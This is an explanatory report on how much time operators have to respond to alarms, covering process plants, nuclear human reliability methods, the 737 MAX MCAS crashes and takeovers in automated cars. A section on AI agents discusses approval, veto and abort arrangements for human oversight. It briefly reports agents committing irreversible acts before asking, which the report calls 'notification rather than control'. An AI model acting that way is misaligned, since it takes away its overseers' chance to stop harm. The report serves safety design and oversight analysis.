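# Human response to automated alarms: when could an operator have prevented the harm?

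## What happens between an alarm and the harm?

An alarm signals that something has gone wrong in a process and that a person needs to respond soon. Factories, power stations, aircraft, cars and trading systems all use alarms because automation does the routine work while a human operator stands by in case it fails. The operator may be a technician in a control room, a pilot, a driver, or an office worker who has left an AI agent (software that plans and carries out tasks by itself) running on a laptop. When harm follows an alarm, people tend to ask why the operator did not stop it. The answer depends on how much time there was between the alarm and the harm, and on how much of that time the equipment took before the operator could respond and after they had acted.

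Policy on automated decisions relies on the same idea. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), treats the time when a system is running as critical for human oversight, because a person can still step in before the system's output takes effect. According to the paper, this works only if the person has enough time to react and an interface that supports timely intervention.

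### What counts as an alarm

The usual definition of an alarm comes from the process industries, such as oil refining and chemicals. Two standards, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, define it as a sound or visible sign that alerts the operator to a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". *When is an alarm not an alarm*, from the safety consultancy exida, explains that this excludes database entries that no operator sees, messages for maintenance technicians, and reports that a step in an automated sequence has finished. Engineers call a signal a "notice" if it needs no timely response, and a "prompt" if it needs one as part of normal operation, such as a request for authorisation. exida's *Alarm Management* adds that an alarm must have a defined operator response, and that a condition should not have an alarm if nobody needs to respond promptly.

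An automatic shutdown, or trip, may use the same kind of sensor and limit as an alarm, but it halts the process without waiting for anyone. The HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes the two by the response. In its *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a safety alarm includes a human response and output equipment that the operator works, directly or indirectly. The ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, separates the two further. Under its *Early initiation of safety systems*, operators should be able to start a safety system but not to cancel a correct automatic action, and for fast faults the automatic system should cope for a period without their help.

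On a fuel tank, the levels that trigger a status message, an alarm and a trip can be centimetres apart. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, by the Process Safety Leadership Group, a British group of regulators and industry, works through real examples. One tank overfills at 19.50 metres. The control system should end the transfer at the normal fill level, 19.02 metres, and may notify the operator that the fuel has reached it. The alarm is at 19.22 metres and the trip at 19.42. At the highest filling rate, 1,200 cubic metres an hour, the fuel takes five minutes to rise from the normal fill level to the alarm, five more to reach the trip, and another two to overfill the tank. The group requires that operators be able to tell the notification clearly from the alarm, because the alarm has the higher priority.

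Both layers can fail, as they did at the Buncefield oil depot in England. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) describes how a faulty level sensor kept the high-level alarm from reaching the operator. The independent switch that should then have shut off the flow also failed, so the tank overflowed and an explosion followed.

### The chain, step by step

The timing is easier to follow in a simpler tank, which has an automatic pump to fill it and a stop button for the operator. The level rises 1 cm per second, and an alarm sounds when 60 cm of spare height remain. If nobody does anything, the tank overflows one minute after the level passes the alarm mark. The level rises about fifteen times as fast as in the fuel tank above, where it climbs about 4 cm a minute, but people argue about whether the operator had a chance mostly in cases where time was short.

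The chain begins when the level crosses the mark. *Lead process safety metrics*, from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), describes this as a measurement passing a set limit on its way to an undesirable or unsafe value. A sensor has to register the crossing. The control system may then filter the reading, because ripples on the surface could otherwise turn the alarm on and off every few seconds. One common filter is an "on-delay", which holds the alarm back until the level has stayed above the mark for a set time. The IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) lists such delays among the things a designer must decide for an alarm. The operator has no part in events until the signal reaches the control room and a horn sounds or a line appears on a screen.

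Akintoye and Harrow describe the operator's part as "Detect-Understand-Decide-Act". According to *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, noticing an alarm is fairly quick if someone is there and other alarms do not hide it. Understanding the problem and deciding what to do can take much longer. On a well-run site the operator may never have met the situation before, and without regular drills may not know the right response. The action might be pressing a button that closes a valve, or radioing a colleague who then has to walk to the right part of the plant and close it by hand.

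After the operator presses the button, liquid keeps flowing while the command reaches the pump or valve and the pump runs down or the valve closes. The fuel storage guidance therefore counts its response times until flow into the tank has completely stopped.

| Step | Who or what does it | Where the time counts |
|---|---|---|
| Level crosses the alarm mark | The process | The clock starts |
| Sensor registers it; filter lets it through | The system | Interface latency |
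| Horn sounds or screen shows the alarm | The system | Interface latency |
| Notice, understand, decide, act | The operator | Required time |
| Command travels to the pump or valve | The system | Interface latency |
| Pump stops and the level stops rising | The system | Interface latency |

### Five times to keep apart

*Time to harm* runs from the moment the process crosses the alarm threshold to the moment when nobody can prevent the harm any longer, assuming that no one acts. Akintoye and Harrow estimate it with a division:

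time to harm = (value at which the harm occurs − value at the alarm setting) ÷ rate of change

For the tank, this is 60 cm divided by 1 cm per second, or 60 seconds. The same calculation works for temperature or pressure. In a chemical plant that the two engineers modelled, a compressor had an alarm at 80 °C and a design limit of 120 °C, so the time to harm was the time the gas took to heat up by 40 °C. They used the design limit because nobody knows exactly when a machine will fail. The rate of change in the formula is called the *automation speed*, which is how fast the process moves towards harm.

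*Interface latency* is the sum of the system's own delays on both sides of the operator: sensing, filtering and displaying the alarm, then transmitting and carrying out the command. What it leaves over is the *response window*. *Required time* is what the operator needs in order to notice, understand, decide and act, and the *margin* is the difference:

response window = time to harm − interface latency

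margin = response window − required time

If the margin is negative, the operator is too late.

An analyst can mistakenly count the same delay twice. If a valve takes ten seconds to close, those ten seconds are part of interface latency. If the analyst also moves the point of no return ten seconds earlier, because a later command would not have worked, they subtract the same ten seconds again. For the tank, the analyst can avoid this by ending time to harm when the liquid reaches the rim, the last moment at which even an instant halt would have helped.

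Engineers also measure the available time from different events. The process-safety standard that Akintoye and Harrow quote counts from the original failure, which may come well before any alarm, whereas their own formula counts from the alarm setting. According to Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents*, nuclear analysts can count from reactor shutdown to the undesired end state, but must then subtract the delay before the operators receive their first cue. A claim that "the operator had ten minutes" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which event the ten minutes are counted from.

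Required time is the hardest of these quantities to estimate, because it varies between people and between occasions. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, lists reasons for this in its guidance on what operators do by hand outside the control room after a fire. A door may be locked or a handwheel stiff. The person who has to act may be on the far side of the plant when the fire starts. Smoke slows people down, and some are less comfortable than others in breathing apparatus. Crews also differ in strength, memory and how they handle time pressure. A rehearsal that ends in time shows that the action is feasible, but another crew might not manage it during a real fire, so the NRC wants extra time on top. The margin is therefore a spread of values, which engineers can use to calculate the probability of responding in time.

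Now suppose the tank's owner installs a faster pump and changes nothing else. The alarm still sounds with 60 cm to spare, but the liquid covers that distance sooner. The sensor, the screen and the valve take as long as before, so the response window shrinks by all of the lost time. If the pump is fast enough, nobody could read the message and reach for the button in time.

A slow stop command also shortens the time an operator has to respond. The command may wait in a queue behind other traffic, or the valve may close slowly, so the tank can overflow even if the operator presses the button while there is still room in it. Once the system's delays add up to the full time to harm, the response window is zero, and even a person with instant reactions would fail. The presence of a stop button is therefore a poor guide to whether the operator had time to prevent the spill.

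### Approval, veto and abort

The tank operator has to interrupt a process that is already under way. In other systems the person has a different job, and the difference is clearest when the person doesn't respond.

Under an *approval* arrangement, the system waits until someone agrees. Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, adapts a scale of human control over weapons from research on supervisory control. Approval is the level at which a program selects a target and a human must approve it before the attack. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the same arrangement for AI agents when an action is irreversible or high-stakes, such as deleting data or sending money. Because no response counts as a refusal, an operator who is slow or asleep delays the action.

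That holds only if the dangerous step is the one awaiting approval. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) mentions cases in which an agent asks a researcher whether to *stop* a procedure. If the procedure continues while the agent waits, it will keep running when the researcher doesn't answer. Similarly, a controller on the tank that waited for permission to close the valve would give no protection if the operator were absent.

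Under a *veto* arrangement, the system announces what it will do and goes ahead unless someone objects within a set time. Sharkey places this one step further from human control, with the program selecting the target and the human having a restricted time to veto it. Silence counts as consent, even if the operator has left the room or is still reading. The designer sets the operator's *fixed response window* in advance, and it may bear little relation to how long the decision takes. The designer also chooses the *timeout default*, which is what the system does if the window closes without an answer. For unanswered approval requests, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests notifying the user again, proceeding with a safe default, or aborting gracefully. If a request counts as approved after five minutes without an answer, the arrangement is a veto, even if the screen labels it as approval.

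Under an *abort* arrangement, the process runs until someone stops it, as in the tank example. The system doesn't prompt the operator for a response, so silence is normal and doesn't show what the operator thinks or has noticed. The process itself sets the deadline, so no timer announces it. An abort arrangement therefore depends heavily on its alarm, because without one the operator may have no reason to check the process.

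Real products mix these arrangements. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes settings that let users of its Claude models always allow an action, require approval for it, or block it. Because people sometimes stop paying attention to repeated requests, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, also has a mode in which the user approves a whole plan at the start and can intervene at any point while the agent carries it out. This is one approval followed by an abort arrangement. Experienced users seem to move in the same direction. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports a company study which found that they approved fewer single steps, let the agent work alone for longer (more than forty minutes in the longest sessions), and interrupted more often when something looked unusual.

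People may have little choice but to rely on interrupting automated actions instead of approving each one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes approving every action as impossible once agents carry out long and complex chains of them, and recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by risk and reversibility. Between those points, safety depends on monitoring and interruption, and therefore on how much time there is between an alarm and the harm. If an operator misses an alarm, a pump that should have been stopped keeps running, whereas a payment that needs approval stays unsent if the operator misses the request.

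Some arrangements called oversight leave no response window. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), which proposes a control layer for robots, lists "review-only" as one of five modes of human authority, alongside approval before an action and the power to interrupt one. Review after the event can improve later runs but cannot stop the one under review. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls it "notification rather than control" when an agent commits an irreversible act before asking.

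## How do engineers check that there is enough time to respond?

Engineers usually check this when they design a plant. They estimate how long the process would take to become dangerous, which chemical engineers call the *process safety time*, and compare it with the time an operator is likely to need. They then decide whether the design may rely on a person at all. To calculate process safety time, Akintoye and Harrow subtract the alarm setting (the setpoint) from the hazard value and divide by the rate of change, the same calculation that gave the tank its 60 seconds. The rate of change comes from the flow of mass or energy through the equipment. For a vessel of known shape, for example, the flows in and out determine how fast the level changes.

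### When the clock starts

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, defines process safety time as starting at the original failure rather than at the alarm. The process is therefore already drifting during the first part of that period, before the operator has any signal.

The difference can be small or large, as the figures from Akintoye and Harrow's study of a xylene plant show. The last column gives the share of the total change still to come when the alarm sounds.

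| Measurement | Normal value | Alarm | Limit | Change still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas temperature at compressor outlet | 62 °C | 80 °C | 120 °C | 69% |
| Pressure in the column (bar above atmospheric) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 94% |
| Liquid at the bottom of the column (% of volume) | 33% | 20% | 5% | 54% |

If each measurement changed at a steady rate, the two definitions would give nearly the same time for the pressure alarm. For the liquid level, almost half the time under the standard's definition would pass before the alarm. If an engineer calculated ten minutes by that definition and allowed the operator all ten, the operator would actually have a little over five minutes, minus whatever time the equipment used.

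### The xylene column

The column in this study separates a refinery feed into benzene, xylene-type compounds and heavier ones. A hazard review of the plant had listed what could go wrong, and Akintoye and Harrow calculated the process safety time for several of these problems. They began with the formula, then checked and adjusted the answers with a computer model of the column, its pipes and its shutdown valves. The formula assumes a constant rate of change, but a real process can speed up or slow down as it moves away from normal.

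In each run, the engineers let the model settle into normal operation, introduced a fault, and timed how long it took to get from the alarm setpoint to the design limit. For the compressor, they closed the valve that supplies refrigerant to a condenser, which made the gas temperature rise. To raise the pressure, they shut the valve at the top of the column. For the liquid level, they cut off the feed and assumed that a failed level sensor had made the control valve open fully, so that the column drained. They assumed that vapour would break through the bottom when the level fell to 5%.

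Akintoye and Harrow compared the three calculated times with a minimum of 20 to 30 minutes for an operator's response to a safety alarm. That minimum comes from EEMUA 191, an alarm guide from a British association of equipment users. All three times were well below it. Akintoye and Harrow concluded that the alarms could not count as an *independent protection layer*, meaning a safeguard that a risk calculation may credit separately from the others. They still gave each alarm a priority, based partly on its calculated time. An operator might well respond to an alarm successfully, but the plant's risk calculation could not assume that.

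The study modelled equipment and did not test any operators, and the 20 to 30 minutes is a general planning figure that ignores how hard the particular response is. The study therefore does not show that an operator would have been too late. Closing one clearly labelled valve may take far less time. The fuel tank described earlier would also miss the minimum, because at the highest filling rate it would overfill seven minutes after its alarm, though HSE leaves tanks of that type to separate guidance. If a design fails the 20-minute test, engineers should not rely on an operator to respond in time. Judging whether a particular operator could have prevented a particular accident requires a closer look at both the time available and the time needed.

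The edition matters when someone cites these documents in a dispute. Akintoye and Harrow used the 2007 edition of EEMUA 191 and the 2004 edition of IEC 61511. HSE's guidance, last updated in December 2020, cites the third edition of EEMUA 191, a 2017 edition of IEC 61511 and the 2015 edition of the alarm standard IEC 62682. The IEC has since replaced the 2015 edition of IEC 62682 with the 2022 edition.

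### How much credit an alarm earns

If an alarm gives the operator enough time to respond, designers can estimate how much it lowers the risk, which engineers express as a risk reduction factor. A safeguard with a factor of 10 fails no more than once in every ten times it is needed, and one with a factor of 100 fails no more than once in a hundred. If a hazard would otherwise cause an accident once in 10,000 years and the company's target is once in 100,000, the company needs safeguards that reduce the risk by a further factor of 10.

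HSE lets a company claim a risk reduction factor of up to 10 for an alarm with an operator's response. It classes this as a "low integrity" safety function, for which the company must keep records, train people and test the equipment. Above 10, HSE treats the whole arrangement, including the operator, as a safety instrumented system, the same category as an automatic trip, and expects it to meet IEC 61511. The standard allows a person to be part of such a system, but HSE gives no figure for how reliable that person is and warns that methods for estimating human reliability need expert users.

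Fialkowski, Garcia and Sands, writing for ISA, the engineering society behind the alarm standard ISA-18.2, put the maximum risk reduction factor for an alarm at 100 and doubt that many plants reach it. They think the best candidates are alarms with a separate display and an obvious response, such as a light outside a shed that warns of a deadly atmosphere inside. They also describe how designers may be tempted to claim too much, by crediting the ordinary control system with a factor of 10 and then an alarm shown through the same system with another 10. They suggest that the combined factor of 100 should be the most anyone claims, because the layer still includes a person.

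Fialkowski and colleagues also advise that it may be wrong to claim any risk reduction from an alarm if operators receive more than 12 alarms an hour on average, if they spend more than 5% of their time in an alarm flood (over ten alarms in ten minutes), or if nobody measures how the alarm system performs. They expect operators to lose confidence in an individual alarm and almost stop responding to it as its share of false alarms approaches half. Operators also come to see an alarm as normal when it stays on for long periods. These are professional judgements, and the three engineers acknowledge that nobody can calculate human performance, only estimate it.

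The factor covers every way the layer can fail, including a dead sensor, a misunderstood message, a stuck valve or an operator who runs out of time. A factor of 10 allows the layer to fail one time in ten, so if the operator is late that often, there is no room for any other kind of failure.

### Manual or automatic in a nuclear plant

Nuclear designers face the same choice under stricter rules. The American Nuclear Society's standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), set minimum intervals for operator actions that follow an automatic reactor shutdown. If the plant's design gave operators at least that long, designers could count on them in the safety analysis. Otherwise, the designers had to automate the action or change the plant so that events moved more slowly. The intervals were not meant as estimates of how long operators actually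 take, and a crew should normally have been faster.

The current edition of the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) dates from 2019, and the society reaffirmed it in October 2024. It covers how a plant should identify, calculate, validate and track the time limits on its manual actions.

The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, published in October 2007, distinguishes between feasible and reliable actions outside the control room after a fire. An action is *feasible* if someone has shown that it can be done within the available time. One success in three attempts is enough. A feasible action is also *reliable* if different crews can repeat it under varying conditions with a high success rate.

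To show feasibility, the plant's analysts estimate the time available, allowing for factors such as a fast or slow fire and a detector that responds late. They then time a crew carrying out the action, from recognising the fire to confirming that the equipment has responded, and compare this with the time available. To show reliability, they must also allow for whatever the demonstration left out, either by using a cautious estimate of the required time from the start or by adding time for each source of uncertainty.

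How much time to add is a matter of judgement. In 2004, a panel of experts working on a proposed NRC rule arrived at a factor of two, so an action that took ten minutes in a demonstration would need twenty minutes available. The NRC later dropped the rule but kept the panel's work as an illustration of how to think about the problem. It states that analysts need not always show a factor of two.

If a deliberately pessimistic calculation leaves the crew too little time, the plant may try to show that a realistic calculation would leave enough, or it may assign more people to the job. The plant needs little analysis when there are several hours to spare. When there are tens of minutes at most and the action is complicated, the NRC accepts that a yes-or-no comparison of the time available with the time needed may not be possible.

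### When both times are uncertain

The alternative is to ask how likely the operator is to be late. Both times then become ranges of values, some more probable than others. Let F(t) be the probability that the operator finishes within time t, and let g(t) describe how the probability of the available time is spread over its possible values. Then:

P(required time > available time) = ∫ [1 − F(t)] g(t) dt, taken from zero to infinity

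The expression in square brackets is the chance that the operator would need more time than a given window allows. The integral averages this chance over all possible window lengths, weighted by how likely each one is. If the window has one fixed length, the result is 1 − F(window).

The formula treats the time available and the time the crew needs as independent. But a severe fire could both shorten the time available and slow the crew down. The formula would then normally understate the chance of failure for an action that usually succeeds.

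The NRC uses this integral in IDHEAS-ECA, its method for estimating how often people fail at a task. The current version is by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment*, and it replaced a version from 2020. The method splits the probability of failure into two parts. P_t is the probability that the time runs out although the operator works normally and makes no mistakes. P_c is the probability that the operator goes wrong although there is enough time. They might miss the signal, misunderstand it, make a bad decision, carry out the action wrongly or fail to coordinate with another team. The overall probability of failure is:

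P = 1 − (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t)

Time pressure counts toward P_c because people make more mistakes when they hurry. A short window can therefore raise both the risk of running out of time and the risk of error. The NRC's required time also includes how long the plant takes to respond to a command, such as the hours a reactor may take to cool. The tank example counts the equivalent delay as interface latency, which gives the same margin.

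An example in the NRC's guidance shows how much the estimated probability of a late response depends on how analysts model the available time, even when the crews and plant stay the same. Half of the crews finish within 20 minutes and 95% within 24. The available time has a median of 30 minutes and a 95th percentile of 35. If both times are treated as uncertain, the probability of a late response is 0.29%. If the available time is fixed at 30 minutes, the probability drops to 0.013%, about twenty times lower, because the calculation no longer includes cases where a crew is slow and the available time is short. Modeling the available time with a Weibull distribution, which gives more weight to short times, raises the probability to 2.5%.

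Separating the two kinds of failure also helps show which remedy would work. *Human Reliability Analysis of See-and-Flee Actions* (Franklin, Grasso and Levine, 2022) applies IDHEAS-ECA to workers who have 60 seconds to escape a leak of uranium hexafluoride, a toxic and corrosive chemical used in making nuclear fuel. The 60 seconds begin when the leak starts, and the workers must notice a white cloud before they can react.

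| Setting | Too little time (P_t) | Error despite enough time (P_c) | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small room, door 3 m away | 0.3% | 20% | 20% |
| Large hall, door 30 m away | 27% | 17% | 39% |
| Outdoor yard, gate 30 m away | 41% | 20% | 53% |

Most of the errors came from the assumption that a worker might stay to finish a job because leaving it could make the plant unsafe. Without this conflict, the total for the small room would fall from 20% to 4%. In the yard, where the worker also has to lift a heavy pin out of the gate, it would fall only from 53% to 43%. Training people to leave a job unfinished would solve most of the problem in the small room, but the yard needs a nearer exit or a gate that opens faster.

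The time figures are shaky because they rest on estimates by the three analysts, who did not time any workers. For the large hall, their separate estimates gave probabilities of 1%, 2% and 50%. The analysts also made a statistical error. They treated their shortest and longest estimates as the 5th and 95th percentiles and assumed that these lie four standard deviations apart, but the distance is about 3.3 on the normal curve they used. Correcting this raises the small room's figure from 0.3% to about 1.2% and changes the other two much less.

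### Where the two distributions come from

Analysts often have only a single number for the time operators need to respond and another for the time available. Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability*, warn that such numbers can hide the risk from differences between crews and conditions. They used many records of control-room crews in simulated accidents to build a basic distribution of required times, which analysts can adjust for the factors that apply in a particular case. For the available time, the team relied on research, data and expert advice.

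Coles, Baweja and Jefferson (2024), in *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application*, describe how they gathered that advice. Eight specialists took part in 2022. Six of them, four from the NRC and two from industry, met online for two and a half hours in July. They answered three broad questions about how to estimate the two times and what makes the estimates uncertain. Each had an equal turn of four or five minutes per question, so that no one could dominate, and could correct the written record afterwards. The other two answered by email because they were prominent former advisers to the NRC, and the organisers thought their presence might sway the rest.

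The exercise was modest, and Coles and colleagues present it that way. They asked about methods and experience but did not ask for probabilities or seek agreement. They had no resources for a trial run or for independent reviewers to follow the process. The two email contributors acknowledged that their practice was no longer current. Such a study can improve the advice given to analysts, but it can't supply the missing measurements.

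Chang (2024), in *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis*, describes the remaining gaps in the evidence on required times. These times generally fit a lognormal distribution better than the alternatives. This is a lopsided curve in which most people finish near the middle and a few take much longer. One measure of its spread is the 95th percentile divided by the median (the time by which half have finished). Chang considers a ratio of two a reasonable upper bound for long actions, but the ratio could reach six in one set of control-room experiments. Short actions tend to vary more. The records also include crews that made mistakes and recovered, although P_t is supposed to exclude mistakes. There is little data on work outside control rooms.

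Even less is known about the available time. Operators can change it themselves, for instance by adjusting the flow of water to a reactor's steam generators. Until better guidance exists, Chang recommends using a fixed value in ordinary risk assessments. The NRC's 2022 guidance also allows this, but warns that a fixed value makes P_t too low. The result is therefore optimistic wherever the available time is comfortably longer than the typical response.

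### The tank, worked through

A few lines of arithmetic are enough to check the tank example. Suppose, for illustration, that the time an operator needs follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 30 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.5. Half of all responses then take less than 30 seconds, and one in twenty takes more than about 68. Suppose also, for now, that the equipment adds no delay, so the operator has the full 60 seconds.

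The logarithm of a lognormal time follows the ordinary bell curve. The calculation therefore has three steps:

1. Find the response window: the distance to the rim divided by the speed of the rising liquid, minus interface latency.
2. Divide the window by the median, take the natural logarithm and divide by 0.5. The result, z, is the number of standard deviations between the window and the median.
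3. Look up the share of the bell curve that lies above z. This is the probability that the operator is too late.

For the original tank, the window is 60 ÷ 1 − 0 = 60 seconds. The natural logarithm of 60 ÷ 30 is 0.693, and dividing by 0.5 gives a z of 1.39. About 8% of the curve lies above that value. The other cases are calculated the same way.

| Case | Time to harm | Interface latency | Response window | z | Too late |
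|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tank | 60 s | 0 s | 60 s | 1.39 | 8% |
| Slow alarm and valve | 60 s | 15 s | 45 s | 0.81 | 21% |
| Pump twice as fast | 30 s | 0 s | 30 s | 0 | 50% |
| Both changes | 30 s | 15 s | 15 s | −1.39 | 92% |

The operator is equally quick in all four rows. With the faster pump alone, the window equals the median response time, so half of all responses come too late. In the last row, the faster pump halves the time to harm but not the latency, so the window is 30 − 15 = 15 seconds. Halving the second row's 45-second window would instead give 22.5 seconds and a failure rate of 72%, which is far too low.

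The two changes together also add more risk than the sum of their separate effects. The delay alone adds about 13 percentage points to the original 8% and the faster pump alone adds about 42, but together they add 83. This makes it hard to say how much of the added risk is due to each change, which matters when people divide responsibility.

Some of these figures depend strongly on the assumed spread. With the log standard deviation of 0.28 that the NRC suggests for control-room actions, the original tank fails 0.7% of the time. With the widest spread that Chang mentions, where the 95th percentile is six times the median, it fails 26% of the time. The faster pump's 50% is the same under any spread because it depends only on the median. If a demonstration takes the median 30 seconds, the original tank also satisfies the factor of two from the NRC's fire panel. Allowing twice the demonstrated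 time can therefore leave a failure rate of under 1% or over 25%, depending on how much operators vary.

The window may also be uncertain, perhaps because the filling rate changes from day to day. If it too follows a lognormal distribution, with a median of 60 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.2, the integral reduces to the same three steps with a wider spread. The combined log standard deviation is the square root of 0.5² + 0.2², or 0.54, which gives a z of 1.29 and raises the original tank's failure rate from 8% to 10%.

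HSE's factor of 10 allows the operator to fail 10% of the time, so being late 10% of the time leaves no allowance for other errors. With the fixed 60-second window, the operator is late slightly less often, but a 2% chance of misreading the alarm would use up the remaining allowance. Once the alarm and valve take 15 seconds, the operator is late about one time in five, and the designer can't claim a factor of 10 however well the operator understands the alarm.

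## How long do people take, and do fixed windows allow for it?

The 30-second median for the tank operator was only an illustration. Regulators and designers who rely on a person to respond also have to choose a response time. They use about four seconds for an airline pilot, ten for the driver of an automated car, and 20 to 30 minutes for an operator in a process plant. Some of these figures are assumptions about how quickly people respond, and others are fixed windows that a system has to leave open for a response. Accident investigators and researchers have since measured what people do in such settings.

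### The pilots of the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed shortly after take-off, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights a faulty sensor gave far too high a value for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Software called MCAS then repeatedly pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The pilots could counter each push by moving the stabiliser back with trim switches on the control wheel, or stop the pushes with two cutout switches.

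KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, states in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that before the aircraft entered service, Boeing expected a crew to respond to an unwanted MCAS push within three seconds, in line with guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. Other FAA guidance, on failures of automatic flight systems, allows at least one second to recognise the failure and then at least three more before recovery begins. Together, these minimums make up the four seconds that House Transportation Committee Democrats (2020) give in their account of the aircraft's certification.

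In the guidance on automatic flight systems, these delays are minimums. A test pilot, who knows what is coming, has to wait at least that long so that the test shows whether the aircraft can tolerate a slow response. Boeing used a similar figure as a maximum for ordinary crews, who would have no warning.

The figure also influenced the design. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* says Boeing rated the failure "major", the second-mildest of four categories, partly because it expected pilots to react within four seconds. KNKT explains that a "hazardous" rating would have required a more rigorous failure analysis and generally a second sensor, in addition to the one MCAS relied on.

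Boeing had some evidence of slower responses. The House Democrats found that one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted MCAS push in a simulator, and described the result as "catastrophic". According to CBS News, the test took place in 2012 and six internal reports mentioned it, but the FAA and the airlines never heard of it. The test shows that a professional could take more than twice the assumed time, even in a simulator, though one pilot in one test can't show how often crews would be this slow.

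The flight recorders provide more measurements. The day before the Indonesian crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault and landed safely.

| Who | Action | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's assumption | Respond to the failure | 3 s |
| Boeing test pilot | Diagnose and respond | over 10 s |
| Accident crew, first push | Pull back on the control column | under 2 s |
| Accident crew, second push | Use the trim switches | 8 s |
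| Previous day's crew, first push | First response | 2–3 s |
| Previous day's crew | Find the solution and use the cutout switches | 3 min 40 s |

Three seconds was about right as an estimate of how long pilots took to first pull back on the column. But KNKT notes that they were reacting to the growing force on the column, not to MCAS, and pulling back did not stop MCAS. On the accident flight, MCAS first pushed the nose down for ten seconds, even though the captain responded quickly. If required time is measured up to the action that ends the danger, the previous day's crew needed 220 seconds, 55 times the assumed four seconds.

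They had that long only because they responded partially, by trimming the nose back up through 12 nose-down pushes. KNKT estimates that two full uncorrected pushes were enough to drive the stabiliser to its nose-down limit. At about ten seconds per push, with a five-second pause between them, that takes roughly 25 seconds. On the accident flight, the captain also kept trimming the nose back up for several minutes. After the captain handed over control, the first officer's trim inputs were too small to undo each push. The force on the column reached 103 pounds, well above the 75 pounds that the regulations allow, and the crew could no longer hold their altitude.

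The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches after MCAS pushed the nose down a second time, and used them soon afterwards. But the stabiliser was still out of position, so they had to keep pulling to stay level. The recorder data suggest that the switches were on again about half a minute before impact, when MCAS pushed once more. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* puts the crash at six minutes after take-off. The pilots therefore had to both find the right switches and bring the aircraft back to a condition they could sustain.

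### Why several alerts broke the assumption

In its simulator tests, Boeing moved the stabiliser directly, at the rate and for the duration that MCAS would have used. The test pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and feel the column getting heavier. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, explains that Boeing did not simulate the sensor fault that could set off MCAS. The tests therefore left out the fault's other effects in the cockpit.

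On the real flights, the fault also activated the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn that the wing is about to stall. Messages appeared that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. These alerts began before MCAS did, because MCAS only works once the pilots have retracted the flaps. The crews were therefore already busy with another problem when MCAS first pushed the nose down.

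Each alert suggested a different procedure. The previous day's captain first carried out the steps for unreliable airspeed from memory. He was reaching for the handbook when an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told him that the aircraft was diving. KNKT suggests that the noise of the stick shaker could have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel, a cue Boeing was counting on. MCAS also moved the stabiliser intermittently, whereas the runaway stabiliser that the cutout procedure is for typically moves continuously. The crews had little chance of recognising the software because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement.

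The tests were easier than the real failure in other ways. The final version of MCAS could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees in one push, but the simulator test went only to 0.6. Boeing's pilots discussed repeated pushes and judged them no worse than a single one because they assumed a crew would fully correct each push before the next. Boeing therefore applied a three-second estimate for one small, isolated problem to a large, recurring one in a noisy cockpit.

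The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses. It recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and that the FAA develop validated methods for checking assumptions about pilots. Its chairman stressed in an NTSB statement that the recommendations were not an analysis of the pilots' own actions. The recorders show that the assumption was wrong for these crews, but three flights are too few to show what most crews would have done.

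### Ten seconds in an automated car

Some cars can drive themselves under certain conditions but still need a driver to take over when they reach their limits. UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane-keeping systems, calls the request to take over a *transition demand*. The car must keep driving after it issues the demand, and must make the demand more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting this manoeuvre, unless there is a severe failure. If a collision is imminent, the car itself must brake or steer.

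The ten seconds are a fixed response window, and if the driver misses it, the vehicle performs the minimum risk manoeuvre by default. A driver who takes eleven seconds therefore does not necessarily crash. This is a major difference from the 737 MAX, where no automatic action protected the passengers if the crew responded late.

Researchers call the time a driver takes to respond the *takeover time* and the window allowed for it the *time budget*. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on both. It reports that mean takeover times in the field's main meta-analysis, which covers 129 studies (Zhang and colleagues, 2019), range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and average 2.72 seconds. Liang and colleagues also calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from separate data on more than 1,100 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers.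 Results from simulators and real cars can therefore differ a lot, and neither average should stand for all drivers.

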